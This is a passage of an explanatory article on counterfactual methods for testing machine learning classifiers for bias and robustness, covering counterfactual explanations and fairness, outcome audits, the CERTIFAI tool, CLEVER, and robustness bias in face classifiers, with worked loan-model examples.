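# Counterfactual methods for measuring bias and robustness of machine learning models

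## What a counterfactual test measures

Counterfactual methods test a machine learning model by changing its input and recording whether its decision changes. Researchers use them to look for bias, meaning that a model treats people differently because of a characteristic such as race or gender, and to measure robustness, meaning how large a change it takes to overturn a decision. The models tested approve loans, label photographs, flag abusive comments, rank job applicants and advise on how urgently a patient needs care.

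Most of these models are classifiers. A classifier takes a description of a case, usually a list of numbers and categories called features, and assigns the case to a class such as "approve" or "reject". Often it does this by computing a score and comparing it with a threshold. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the class changes. An input's distance from that boundary depends on the distance measure chosen, which is a rule that turns the difference between two inputs into a single number. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or gender, on which the decision should not depend. Law or policy determines which attributes are protected.

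A small invented loan model illustrates these terms. It adds an applicant's income in thousands of dollars to ten times their years in the current job, subtracts 15 if the applicant belongs to group B, and approves at 100 or above. Dana, a member of group B with an income of 70 and 4 years in the job, scores 70 + 40 − 15 = 95 and is rejected. Lee, also in group B, has an income of 60 and 3 years in the job, and scores 75. Researchers have used the word "counterfactual" for three different changes to these applications, and testing the same model with each can lead to different conclusions.

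### The nearest counterfactual

In research on explaining automated decisions, a counterfactual is the closest input that receives a different decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling the affected person this counterfactual, so that they could contest the decision or act on it without having to understand the model. In their example, a loan applicant learns that an income of £30,000 led to the refusal and that £45,000 would have led to an offer. Dana would learn that another 5,000 dollars would have been enough, and Lee would learn that it would have taken another 25,000.

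To find such an input by computer, Wachter and colleagues hold the model's weights *w* fixed and solve

$$\arg\min_{x'}\ \max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,\bigl(f_w(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

where *x* is the original input, *x′* the candidate, *y′* the output wanted and *d* the distance. The first term penalises candidates that miss the wanted output and the second penalises candidates far from the original. The search solves for *x′*, raises λ so that missing the target costs more, and solves again until the output is close enough. Since a search of this kind can get stuck on a solution that is only the best in its neighbourhood, they run it from several random starting points and keep the best result. Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues (2024), in *On Explaining Unfairness*, write the same problem more simply: minimise the distance between *x* and *x′* subject to *f*(*x′*) ≠ *f*(*x*).

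A great deal hangs on *d*. In raw units, one more year in the job counts as the same distance as one more thousand dollars, although it earns ten times the points, so Dana's nearest counterfactual would be half a year more in the job and no change in income. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the typical gap between a person in the data and the median person:

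$$d(x,x')=\sum_k \frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

Changing a feature that varies widely across the population then adds little to the distance. Summing absolute differences, rather than squared ones as in straight-line distance, also favours counterfactuals that change only a few features, which are easier to explain. Suppose the MAD is 20 for income and 1 for years in the job. Dana can gain her missing 5 points through income, at a distance of 5/20 = 0.25, or through tenure, at a distance of 0.5/1 = 0.5, so the nearest counterfactual changes income. If the MAD for tenure were 4, the tenure distance would be 0.125 and the nearest counterfactual would change tenure instead. Neither answer is wrong, but any measure of bias or robustness based on the distance depends on how that distance is defined.

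The nearest counterfactual can reveal bias. If it changes a person's race, Wachter and colleagues note, then the treatment of that person depends on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not rule out bias. In the loan model, suppose the search counts a change of group as a distance of 1. Moving from B to A gains 15 points, but an applicant could gain the same 15 points by raising income, at a distance of only 15/20 = 0.75. So no rejected applicant's nearest counterfactual will involve a change of group, and a reader of these explanations would never learn that the model subtracts 15 points from everyone in group B.

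### The attribute swap

Tests for discrimination usually use an attribute swap, which is a copy of an input in which only the protected attribute, or the words that signal it, has changed. In text, the swap might turn "He is a nurse" into "She is a nurse". The idea is older than machine learning. Experimenters have long sent employers identical résumés under different names. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) applies the idea to software, with the question of whether a bank's model would have approved an applicant of another gender with the same income, credit score and employment status. In *Mutatis Mutandis*, Álvarez and Ruggieri (2024) call the altered copy the *ceteris paribus* ("with all else equal") comparator and describe it as the standard one in discrimination testing.

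The usual summary of a swap test is the flip rate, the share of inputs whose decision changes. Swapping Dana to group A raises the score by 15 points to 110, which is an approval. Swapping Lee also raises the score by 15 points, but only to 90, which is still a rejection. The flip rate for the two is one half, and an auditor who tested only Lee would record no bias, even though the model scored both applicants 15 points lower because of their group. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) identifies a similar problem, that a direct comparison can miss discrimination when the person and the counterfactual are close to the decision boundary but on the same side of it.

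Distance recovers what the flip rate misses. With the group fixed at B, Lee needs 25 more of income; with the group fixed at A, Lee needs 10. The difference is the 15-point penalty, now visible in a case where the decision never moved. The flip rate, by contrast, mixes the size of the penalty with the number of people who happen to stand near the threshold. If every applicant in group B scored below 85, the flip rate would be zero and the penalty exactly as large as before. (A swap of one attribute alone has a further weakness, which is that it can produce a person unlike anyone in the real population.)

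### The causal counterfactual

Being in group B may also have shaped the other entries on Lee's form. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines a counterfactual in which changing the protected attribute also changes whatever depends on it. Computing one requires a causal model, which is a set of equations that describe how each observed feature arises from other features and from unobserved background factors.

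Suppose local employers hire members of group B one year later than comparable members of group A, and that income does not depend on group. Then years in the job equal *u* for group A and *u* − 1 for group B, where *u* is a background factor specific to each person. Kusner and colleagues calculate the counterfactual in three steps taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Abduction infers the background factor from the form. Lee has 3 years in the job and belongs to group B, so *u* = 4. Action sets the group to A. Prediction recalculates everything that depends on group. Lee now has 4 years in the job and scores 60 + 40 = 100, which is an approval, whereas the attribute swap left Lee rejected.

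A predictor Ŷ is counterfactually fair, on their definition, if for every person with features *x* and attribute *a*,

$$P\bigl(\hat Y_{A\leftarrow a}(U)=y \mid X=x, A=a\bigr)=P\bigl(\hat Y_{A\leftarrow a'}(U)=y \mid X=x, A=a\bigr)$$

for every output *y* and every other value *a′* that the attribute could take. The subscript *A* ← *a′* means "had the attribute been *a′*", and *U* stands for the background factors. Both sides condition on the same actual person; only the left-hand side leaves that person's group as it was.

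A model can fail the causal test even if it ignores the protected attribute. Without the 15-point penalty, the loan model does not use group, so an attribute swap never changes the score. But Lee scores 90 and would have scored 100 if employers had hired group B on time, so the model still fails. Kusner and colleagues show that a predictor passes if it uses only quantities that the protected attribute does not influence. Here that means scoring *u* instead of years in the job, which credits members of group B with an extra year. An attribute swap on the repaired model would then show a 10-point difference in favour of group B. The tests give different results because they hold different things fixed. Álvarez and Ruggieri mark this difference by calling the causally adjusted copy the *mutatis mutandis* comparator, "with the appropriate adjustments being made".

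The drawback is that the definition depends on a causal model. Kusner and colleagues concede that structural equations are in general unfalsifiable, even for someone who can run experiments on every variable, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) adds that applying the definition requires choosing which counterfactual worlds to consider and what makes one of them close to the actual world. In Lee's case, the one-year hiring delay was an assumption. If the delay had been six months, Lee would have scored 95 and still been rejected.

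Fragkathoulas and colleagues warn that counterfactual explanations have no direct relation to counterfactual fairness, despite the shared word. Counterfactual fairness, as Kusner and colleagues define it, requires the decision to stay the same when the protected attribute changes. Wachter and colleagues generate counterfactual explanations by looking for the change to the input that produces a different decision, and they make no causal assumptions.

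### Stability tests and outcome audits

Counterfactual tests can be compared with two older families of test. The first, stability tests, make changes that should not matter, such as adding a little noise to an image or paraphrasing a text, and count how often the output changes. In the loan model, the change might be an error in the recorded income. If the error is equally likely to fall anywhere between −6 and +6, Dana's rejection turns into an approval one time in twelve and Lee's never does. The result depends on how close each applicant is to the decision boundary, not on their group. Stability tests still help measure bias because they supply a baseline. If rewording a text changes as many decisions as changing the patient's gender does, the changes seen in the gender test are weak evidence that gender was the cause.

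An outcome audit alters no inputs. It compares what happened to different groups. Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, requires equal rates of favourable decisions:

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid A=0)=P(\hat Y=1\mid A=1)$$

Equal opportunity, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, requires equal rates only among people whose true outcome *Y* is the good one, which for a loan means the people who would repay:

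$$P(\hat Y=1\mid A=0,Y=1)=P(\hat Y=1\mid A=1,Y=1)$$

Say 100 people apply from group A and 100 from group B, and the bank approves 60 from A and 45 from B. The demographic parity gap is 15 percentage points. If 80 in each group would repay, and the bank approves 56 of those in group A and 40 in group B, the equal opportunity gap is 70% minus 50%, or 20 points. Auditors rarely require a gap of exactly zero. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) treats a model as compliant if the gap stays within a tolerance δ that a regulator sets.

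Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity on two grounds. A bank could satisfy it by approving creditworthy people from one group and picking at random from the other, as long as the approval rates matched. And if repayment rates differ between groups, demographic parity rules out even a model that predicts repayment perfectly. Equal opportunity avoids both problems, but checking it requires knowing who would have repaid, and a bank never finds that out about the people it turned away.

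Hardt and colleagues call both measures "oblivious" because they depend only on decisions, true outcomes and group membership. People outside the company can therefore use them without seeing the model or its features. But models that reach the same totals in different ways get the same results. Suppose applicants from group B earned 15,000 dollars more than applicants from group A and were otherwise alike. The loan model's penalty on every group B applicant would cancel their income advantage, so approval rates would match and the audit would show demographic parity despite the penalty.

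Researchers dispute how far counterfactual fairness departs from demographic parity. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that any algorithm satisfying counterfactual fairness also satisfies demographic parity, and that any algorithm satisfying demographic parity can be trivially modified to satisfy counterfactual fairness. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects the equivalence in its title. Under counterfactual fairness, members of group B would have had the same approval rate had they belonged to group A. Rosenblatt's first claim, that this implies equal approval rates in the actual population, also requires assuming that the two groups do not differ in background factors for reasons unconnected with group membership. The inference fails if, for example, the bank's advertising happened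 to reach richer people in group A than in group B.

### Access to the model

The access a model's owner grants determines what a tester can measure. With black-box access, the tester submits inputs and sees only the model's decisions. Grey-box access adds output probabilities or scores. White-box access adds the weights, so the tester can also compute gradients, which measure how the output responds to a small change in each feature.

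For the loan model, the levels of access differ mostly in how much effort the test takes. A black-box tester can resubmit Lee's application with different incomes, halving the range each time, and needs about seven queries to find that approval starts at 85. About seven more queries with the group set to A show that approval then starts at 70. A grey-box tester who sees scores needs only two queries, which return 75 and 90, and the difference is the penalty. A white-box tester can read the −15 from the model. Large neural networks have no single coefficient to look up, but their gradients can direct the search towards the boundary.

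Sources label levels of access differently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses "grey-box" for any limited view of a system's inner workings, including neuron activations, and "outside-the-box" for access to material such as code, documentation and training data. The US standards agency NIST (2025) counts attacks that use confidence scores as black-box. Pitsiorlas and colleagues note that some people call access to logits, the raw numbers a model turns into probabilities, white-box. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) avoids this inconsistency by treating access as a scale, from the output to the logits and then inwards layer by layer. It describes an unresolved dispute in which auditors want more access and companies cite trade secrets and privacy.

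### Why one distance might serve for both bias and robustness

Research on robustness arrived at the nearest counterfactual independently. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that the model gets it wrong, such as a photograph the model mislabels after changes too faint to see. Finding one means finding a small change that crosses the decision boundary, which Wachter and colleagues call "a counterfactual by a different name". *DeepFool* (2015) measured a classifier's robustness by the average size of the smallest such change. As *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains, the algorithm treats the boundary as straight near the current input, steps to it, and repeats until the label changes. If the boundary is straight, one formula gives the distance. In the loan model, with group fixed and features in raw units, the distance is the shortfall in points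 divided by √(1² + 10²), or about 0.5 for Dana and 2.5 for Lee.

Robustness requires that any input within a small distance of the original get nearly the same output. Individual fairness, as Kusner and colleagues summarise it, requires that similar people get similar predictions. *fAux* (2022) finds these conditions almost identical mathematically, but says that the first tests for weakness against anomalous inputs and the second for sensitivity to protected attributes. The suitable measure of distance also depends on the purpose. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes a tension between the imperceptible changes an attacker wants and the few, achievable changes that are useful to a rejected applicant.

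Still, it is convenient to measure robustness and bias with the same distances. A tester can average them over everyone to measure robustness and within each group to measure bias, as *CERTIFAI* (Sharma, Henderson and Ghosh, 2019) does. The group averages need more care than the overall one. Lee and Dana both belong to group B, but Lee is five times as far from approval, entirely because of income and tenure. Two groups can differ in average distance for the same reason, even if the model penalizes neither. Lee's fall from 25 to 10 doesn't have this problem, because both distances are for the same person.

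## CERTIFAI: a robustness score and a fairness score from one search

CERTIFAI is a tool that measures a model's robustness and bias by the distance from inputs to their nearest counterfactuals, and it needs only black-box access to the model. Sharma and colleagues, at the University of Texas at Austin and the software company CognitiveScale, described it in a 2019 preprint and published a revised paper in 2020.

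### The genetic search

For an input *x*, CERTIFAI looks for the closest candidate *c* that receives a different decision, minimising the distance *d*(*x*, *c*). A tester who sees only decisions has no gradients to guide the search towards the decision boundary, so Sharma and colleagues use a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidates and repeatedly recombines and alters the best of them.

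The search starts from random inputs and keeps only those that receive a different decision from *x*. Each candidate *c* has a fitness of 1/*d*(*x*, *c*), so closer candidates are fitter. Selection keeps the fittest candidates. Mutation, with a probability of 0.2, changes some of a candidate's feature values at random. Crossover, with a probability of 0.5, exchanges feature values between candidates. The search then discards any candidate that now receives the original decision, recalculates fitness and begins the next generation. After a set number of generations, it returns the fittest candidate. If the model has many classes, the tester can also require the counterfactual to fall in a particular class.

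In the loan model, Lee has an income of 60 and 3 years in the job. Suppose the random start produces one candidate with an income of 120 and 5 years, and another with an income of 70 and 7 years. The model approves both. With a MAD of 20 for income and 1 for tenure, their distances from Lee are 5 and 4.5. Crossover can combine the lower income with the shorter tenure to produce a candidate with an income of 70 and 5 years, which scores 105 at a distance of 2.5. If mutation then cuts the tenure to 4 years, the score drops to 95 and the search discards the result. The true nearest counterfactual is an income of 85 with no change in tenure, at a distance of 1.25, so a search that stopped at 70 and 5 years would report twice the true distance.

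The reported distance is therefore an upper bound. The boundary is no farther away than the counterfactual the search found, but a closer counterfactual may exist. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that every practical method has the same problem with arbitrary black-box models. That is fair, but the size of the error may differ between models or groups. A model can look robust because its boundary is far away or because the search didn't get close to it, and one group's average distance can exceed another's for either reason.

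### Distances and constraints

For tabular data, the distance adds the MAD-scaled differences in numerical features to a "simple matching" distance for categorical features, which reflects how many of them have changed. The preprint multiplied each part by its share of the features. The 2020 paper dropped those weights, which matters for the tests on race.

For images, Sharma and colleagues use the structural similarity index (SSIM), which matches human judgements of similarity better than pixel-by-pixel differences do. SSIM runs from 0 to 1, with 1 for identical images. They define distance as 1/SSIM, so the distance between identical images is 1 rather than 0.

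Users can restrict the search by limiting a feature to a range or by "muting" it, which fixes it at its current value. One example uses the Pima Indian dataset, a standard set of 768 medical records for predicting diabetes. For one person at high predicted risk, the unrestricted search lowered the body mass index from 35.3 to 10.1, which is not a feasible target. With limits on the features, it instead lowered the person's glucose reading from 115 to 71. In a fairness test, the tester can mute race or gender.

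### One average, two scores

The robustness score, CERScore, is the expected distance between inputs and their nearest counterfactuals *c*\*:

$$\mathrm{CERScore}=\mathbb{E}_{X}\,[\,d(x,c^*)\,]$$

A higher score means that, on average, it takes a larger change to overturn a decision. Because distances in different datasets are not comparable, a normalised version divides by the typical distance between two members of the same class:

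$$\mathrm{NCERScore}=\frac{\mathrm{CERScore}}{\sum_{k} p_k D_k}$$

Here *p*ₖ is the share of inputs in class *k*, and *D*ₖ is the average distance between two members of that class. An NCERScore of 0.5 means the average input is half as far from a different decision as from a typical member of its own class.

The fairness score, burden, is the same expectation taken over one group *g*:

$$\mathrm{Burden}(g)=\mathbb{E}_{g}\,[\,d(x,c^*)\,]$$

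If the groups cover everyone, CERScore is the average of their burdens, weighted by group size. Dana and Lee are at distances of 0.25 and 1.25, so group B has a burden of 0.75. If we include one rejected applicant from group A at a distance of 0.3, the CERScore for the three is (2 × 0.75 + 0.3)/3 = 0.6. A longer distance improves the model's robustness score but counts against the model as a burden on the group.

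The formula doesn't specify whose distances to include. In their experiment, Sharma and colleagues average over rejected people only. But they also describe burden as a weighted version of the proportion of a group that the model rejects, which is true only if accepted people are included with a distance of zero. CognitiveScale's *Certifai Algorithm Primer*, which documents the commercial version, explicitly counts accepted people as zero.

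This choice can change whether the groups appear to carry equal burdens. In the earlier example, the bank approves 60 of 100 applicants from group A and 45 of 100 from group B. If every rejected applicant is at a distance of 1 from approval, averaging over rejected applicants gives both groups a burden of 1. Including accepted applicants as zeros gives burdens of 0.40 for group A and 0.55 for group B. Taken literally, the formula would also include accepted applicants' distance from rejection, so a group whose approvals were very secure would appear to carry a heavy burden. Later studies of loan and income models define burden in still other ways.

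### Three image networks

To test CERScore, Sharma and colleagues compared it with CLEVER, an existing robustness score that requires white-box access. They used three networks trained to label photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, and sampled 50 images from each of 100 classes. For each of the 5,000 images, they searched for the closest image that the network would assign to the original image's second most likely class.

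| Network | CERScore | 95% interval | CLEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 1.17 | 1.09–1.25 | 0.229 |
| MobileNet | 1.08 | 1.06–1.09 | 0.151 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.06 | 1.05–1.08 | 0.137 |

CERTIFAI and CLEVER both rank Inception-v3 first and ResNet-50 last, and the researchers conclude that their tool can evaluate robustness without access to a model's weights. This is weak evidence, because three networks can be ranked in only six ways and a random ranking would match CLEVER's one time in six. The intervals for MobileNet and ResNet-50 also overlap, so only first place is clear, and a random ranking would get that right one time in three.

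Even Inception-v3's first place may be due to a handful of images on which the search did badly. Its interval is about five times as wide as the other two. If it is the usual interval for a mean of 5,000 distances, the standard deviation of those distances must be nearly 3, although their average is 1.17 and none can be below 1. Only a few extremely large distances could produce that combination. For instance, 17 images at a distance of 50 and the rest at 1 would give exactly the reported mean and interval. At a distance of 50, the counterfactual looks almost nothing like the original, which is what a failed search would return.

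Other measurements rank the same networks differently. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the CLEVER score and compared it with the Carlini–Wagner attack, a strong white-box search for adversarial examples. When the attack targeted the second most likely class, the average straight-line distance to an adversarial example was 0.287 for Inception-v3, 0.212 for ResNet-50 and 0.190 for MobileNet, which swaps the last two networks in CERTIFAI's ranking. When it targeted the least likely class, Inception-v3 came last. CLEVER's order also changed with the target, and MobileNet ranked ahead of Inception-v3 for the least likely class. A ranking of networks therefore holds only for a particular kind of change and a particular distance measure.

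Sharma and colleagues also call CERScore the "first ever" robustness score for black-box models. But Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, had already measured networks by distance using decisions alone. Their Boundary Attack starts from an image that the network already gets wrong and moves along the decision boundary towards the original, keeping only steps that leave the image misclassified. They scored each network by the median squared distance across images, divided by the number of input values. ResNet-50 scored 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ and Inception-v3 scored 6.5 × 10⁻⁸, the reverse of CERScore's order. (Inception-v3 normally takes larger images, so the division may account for the reversal.)

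A year later, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, set up a public competition that scored models in a similar way. A model's score was the median, across images, of the smallest successful change found by any of the five best attacks, which had access only to the models' decisions. Using several attacks tightens the upper bound, and using the median keeps a few failed searches from dominating the score. CERScore has neither safeguard, but Sharma and colleagues added a score that also works on tabular data and a fairness measure from the same search.

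### How CLEVER works, and Goodfellow's objection

CLEVER instead estimates a distance within which no counterfactual exists. Let *g*(*x*) be the gap between the network's output for its predicted class and its output for a rival class. The decision changes when the gap closes. If the gap can shrink by at most *L* per unit of distance, the decision cannot change within a distance of *g*(*x*)/*L*. In the loan model the slope is the same everywhere, so this bound equals the exact distance.

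In a neural network the slope varies from place to place, and *L* is the steepest slope anywhere near the input, known as the local Lipschitz constant. Nobody can check every point, so Weng and colleagues sample. They draw 500 batches of 1,024 random points around the image, calculate the gradient at each point and record the steepest in each batch. They then fit a reverse Weibull distribution, a curve for maximum values that has a finite upper end, to the 500 recorded values. The estimated upper end, *L̂*, stands in for *L*:

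$$\mathrm{CLEVER}(x)=\min\left(\frac{g(x)}{\hat L},\,R\right)$$

where *R* is the radius of the region sampled.

The CLEVER score sometimes exceeds the distance to a known adversarial example, which a true lower bound can never do. The Carlini–Wagner attack found an example closer than the CLEVER score for at most 4% of images with MobileNet and ResNet-50, but for 15% to 25% with Inception-v3, depending on the target class. Weng and colleagues note that the differences were fairly small. Still, CLEVER most often overestimates the robustness of Inception-v3, the network it ranks first in the comparison with CERScore.

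Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objects that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". In his counterexample, a staircase function rounds each pixel value to one of a fixed number of levels before it reaches an ordinary, easily fooled network. The network works almost as before and remains easy to fool, but its output is flat between steps, so the gradients at randomly sampled points are zero and CLEVER rates the network as highly robust. CLEVER's theory excludes functions with sudden jumps, so Goodfellow also replaces each jump with a steep, narrow ramp. This makes the function continuous, and narrowing the ramps can make the chance of sampling a point on one arbitrarily small. Rounding errors in a computer can accidentally have the same effect, giving the user a misleadingly good score with no warning.

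*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) answers part of this. CLEVER uses the network's raw outputs, which avoids one common source of vanishing gradients, and it samples many random points, which helps it sample beyond small flat regions. Neither helps with a staircase function that is flat almost everywhere, and the paper proposes an extension for layers of that kind. A 2026 review, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, still includes CLEVER as a way to estimate slopes.

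CERTIFAI has an advantage here because its search does not use gradients, so flat gradients cannot hinder it. But both methods tend to overestimate the distance, CERTIFAI when its search stalls and CLEVER when its samples miss the steepest slope. Both scores may therefore be too high even when they agree.

### The number of queries

Searching without gradients takes many queries to the model. To find a counterfactual for one 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset, Sharma and colleagues ran a population of 30,000 candidates for 1,000 generations. At one query per candidate per generation, that is 30 million queries, which would take more than eight hours at 1,000 queries a second. Storing the model's outputs for unchanged candidates would avoid some of these queries. For each person in the Adult income dataset, the search used 1,000 candidates and 500 generations, or up to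 500,000 queries.

With the MNIST settings, the ImageNet experiment would have taken 150 billion queries per network. A smaller search would have needed fewer queries but been more likely to miss close counterfactuals, because an ImageNet picture has about 190 times as many input values as an MNIST digit. CLEVER needs 512,000 gradient calculations for each image and target class. Brendel and colleagues limited attacks in their competition to 1,000 queries per image.

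Genetic algorithms can search more efficiently than this. *GenAttack* (Alzantot et al., 2018) had already used one to fool an MNIST network with about 2,100 times fewer queries than the best earlier black-box method. *GeCo* (2021) describes a genetic search for tabular data that starts from the original input and changes one feature, or one group of linked features, before trying combinations. On the Adult dataset, the search examined about 15,300 candidates per person.

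*GeCo* also comes closest to an independent test of CERTIFAI's search. Its developers could not get CERTIFAI's code, so they wrote their own version from the published description and compared it with GeCo on 5,000 rejected cases from each of two datasets. Their version of CERTIFAI took 5.6 times as long, returned counterfactuals that were farther away on average, and found none for 2.1% of the Adult cases. The failures are partly an artefact of the reimplementation, which drew the starting population from real records instead of generating it at random, leaving some people with no suitable record to start from. The longer distances matter more for CERScore and burden, because they suggest that the upper bounds can be loose even on small tables.

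### Tabular classifiers and their accuracy

On three small datasets, Sharma and colleagues used NCERScore to compare a decision tree, a small neural network and a support vector machine (SVM), which separates classes with a smooth boundary.

| Dataset | Decision tree: score, accuracy | SVM: score, accuracy | Neural network: score, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pima diabetes | 0.074, 73.25% | 0.387, 81.42% | 0.486, 98.61% |
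| Breast cancer | 0.081, 95.80% | 0.121, 96.50% | 0.124, 96.50% |
| Iris flowers | 0.132, 95.67% | 0.235, 95.67% | 0.241, 95.67% |

The neural network scores highest on every dataset, and the researchers call it the most robust. But its lead over the SVM is only 0.003 on breast cancer and 0.006 on Iris, and the table gives no intervals. The decision tree's low scores are more convincing. On Iris, all three models have the same accuracy, but the tree's boundaries are much closer to the data, a difference that accuracy doesn't capture and that a plot also shows. The robustness score should still be read alongside accuracy, because a model that gives everyone the same answer has no counterfactuals, since no change to the input can flip its prediction.

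Some of the reported accuracies are hard to believe. Sharma and colleagues report a test accuracy of 99.2% for the neural network in their Adult experiments, while models trained on Adult usually reach about 85% to 87%. The gap suggests that the answer leaked into the inputs or that the test data overlapped with the training data.

The preprint's other accuracy figure, 99.6% for Pima, is inconsistent with the size of the test set. The researchers say they set aside 20% of the data for testing, or about 154 people, so one error would give 99.4% and no errors would give 100%. Three errors among all 768 people would give 99.6%, so the figure may include the data used to train the network. Neither problem invalidates the method, but the distances measured on these networks may be a poor guide to ordinary models of income or diabetes.

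### Race and gender on the Adult dataset

Adult contains 48,842 US census records, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Sharma and colleagues took the training examples with the unfavourable outcome and averaged their distances by race. Burden, which they report only in a chart, was higher for Black people and people in the category "Other" than for the remaining groups. They conclude that the model "could" have been unfair. This caution is warranted because differences in education or working hours could also explain the gap. They say the result fits other measures of group fairness but leave a formal comparison to future work, so the experiment does not show what burden would add to an outcome audit.

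The preprint also describes a test for individuals. Sharma and colleagues picked 100 people with unfavourable predictions and ran the search twice for each, once with race or gender held fixed and once with it free to change. They report results for three of them. For one person, freeing race raised fitness from 0.63 to 0.87. Distance is the reciprocal of fitness, so it fell from 1.59 to 1.15, or by about 28%. For another, freeing gender raised fitness from 0.41 to 0.62, which shortened the distance by 34%. For the third, freeing race made no difference. They interpret the first two results as evidence of unfairness and the third as evidence of fairness.

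But freeing any feature, whether race or working hours, only adds options to the search, so the exact minimum distance can only fall or stay the same. A counterfactual that changes race still shows that race affects the model's output. To judge whether 28% is a lot, though, a tester would need to free a harmless feature with a similar number of values and see how far the distance falls. The search is also random, so two runs with identical settings can return different distances. Repeating the run with race muted would show how much of the 28% is noise.

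An unchanged distance doesn't prove fairness either, and whether the distance changes can depend on the formula. The loan model has two numerical features and one categorical feature, so the preprint's weights are 2/3 and 1/3. This example treats both parts of the distance as sums. With group fixed, Lee needs 25 more in income, which gives a weighted distance of 2/3 × 1.25 = 0.83. With group free, Lee could switch to group A and add only 10 in income, which gives 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.5 = 0.67. The distance falls by a fifth, which the test counts as evidence of unfairness. The 2020 formula has no weights, so switching group and adding 10 in income gives a distance of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, while changing income alone gives 1.25. The nearest counterfactual stays the same and the test detects no unfairness, even though the 15-point penalty is the same in both cases.

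### The commercial toolkit

CognitiveScale (2019) launched a commercial version, Cortex Certifai, in September 2019, the same year the preprint appeared. According to the demonstration paper *Certifai* (Henderson, Sharma and colleagues, 2020), it accepted only tabular data. It needed a dataset and the ability to query the model. It reported robustness, fairness and explainability, then combined them with a performance measure such as accuracy into a single trust score, the ATX, using weights that users could set. Because the ATX was a weighted average, high accuracy could make up for unequal burdens.

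The company's primer explains how distances became scores out of 100. The company calculated the robustness score with a proprietary formula, so the score is hard for an outsider to interpret. For fairness, it compared the groups' burdens using the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality. A score of 100 meant equal burdens, and 0 meant that one group bore the entire burden. Because the Gini index depends only on relative sizes, burdens of 0.1 and 0.2 get the same score as burdens of 1 and 2.

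CognitiveScale added disparate impact, which compares groups' rates of favourable decisions, to Certifai's web interface in September 2021, according to its *Changelog*. Users could then run an outcome audit alongside the burden test. Tecnotree, a Finnish company that makes software for telecom operators, bought CognitiveScale's assets, including Certifai, in December 2022 (Tecnotree, 2022). The last version in the changelog includes a notice that the toolkit is no longer available from CognitiveScale's website, and CognitiveScale archived its public code repositories in April 2024. Tecnotree was still advertising Certifai as an AI governance platform in 2025.

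## Face classifiers: which groups lie closest to the decision boundary

Although a long distance to the decision boundary is bad for a rejected loan applicant, it protects a correctly labelled face, because noise or an attacker would have to alter the photograph more to cause an error. In *Fairness Through Robustness*, Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020) examined whether all groups get the same protection. CERScore averages distances over everyone, whereas they compared one group's distances with everyone else's and called a significant difference "robustness bias". A group can be a race or gender, but it can also be a class of object such as "cat", and much of the evidence in this field concerns object classes.

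### Two perfect classifiers

Nanda and colleagues illustrate the idea with two classifiers that both correctly label every point in two subgroups, "round" and "cross". An attacker who can move each point by up to a distance τ can change the first classifier's label for 70% of the round points and 30% of the crosses, and the second classifier's label for 30% of each. Both classifiers make the same decisions on the unaltered points, so an outcome audit would find the same selection rates and error rates for both.

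To measure the difference, they plot a curve for each group *P*:

$$\hat I_P(\tau)=\frac{|\{(x,y)\in P:\ d(x)>\tau,\ \hat y=y\}|}{|P|}$$

Here *d*(*x*) is the distance from *x* to the nearest boundary, *y* is the true label and *ŷ* is the predicted label. The curve shows the share of the group that the model classifies correctly and that lies farther than τ from the boundary. When τ equals the attacker's budget, the first classifier's curve is at 0.3 for the round points and 0.7 for the crosses.

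The comparison includes only correct predictions, because the distance from a wrong prediction to the decision boundary measures how persistent the error is. For example, a network might place a 50-year-old in the under-15 group, and the photograph might have to change a great deal before the network chose a different group. If such distances were included, a group with many errors far from the boundary would appear robust.

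A single score then summarises the curve over all values of τ. With *A* for the area under a curve,

$$\sigma(P)=\frac{A_P-A_{\text{rest}}}{A_{\text{rest}}}$$

A negative score means the group is less robust than the rest. The published formula sums the other groups' curves, but the positive scores in the results make sense only if the curves are averaged. The area under a group's curve equals the group's accuracy multiplied by the average distance for its correctly classified members.

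This makes the score sensitive to accuracy as well as distance. If the correct predictions for two groups lie at an average distance of 1, but the model is right for 70% of one group and 60% of the other, the areas are 0.7 and 0.6. The second group then scores −0.14, although its correct predictions are just as far from the boundary on average. An ordinary comparison of error rates would have found that difference in accuracy. The formal definition avoids the problem by considering only correctly classified points, and dividing the curve by the number of those points would make it consistent with the definition. The problem matters in practice because the networks in the study put only 66% to 71% of UTKFace photographs in the right age group.

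### Estimating the distance

Logistic regression has flat decision boundaries, so the exact distance from an input to a boundary can be calculated from the weights. Deep networks have no such formula, so Nanda and colleagues estimated the distance in two ways.

The first uses two attacks that follow gradients, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner. Like CERTIFAI's search, each gives an upper bound.

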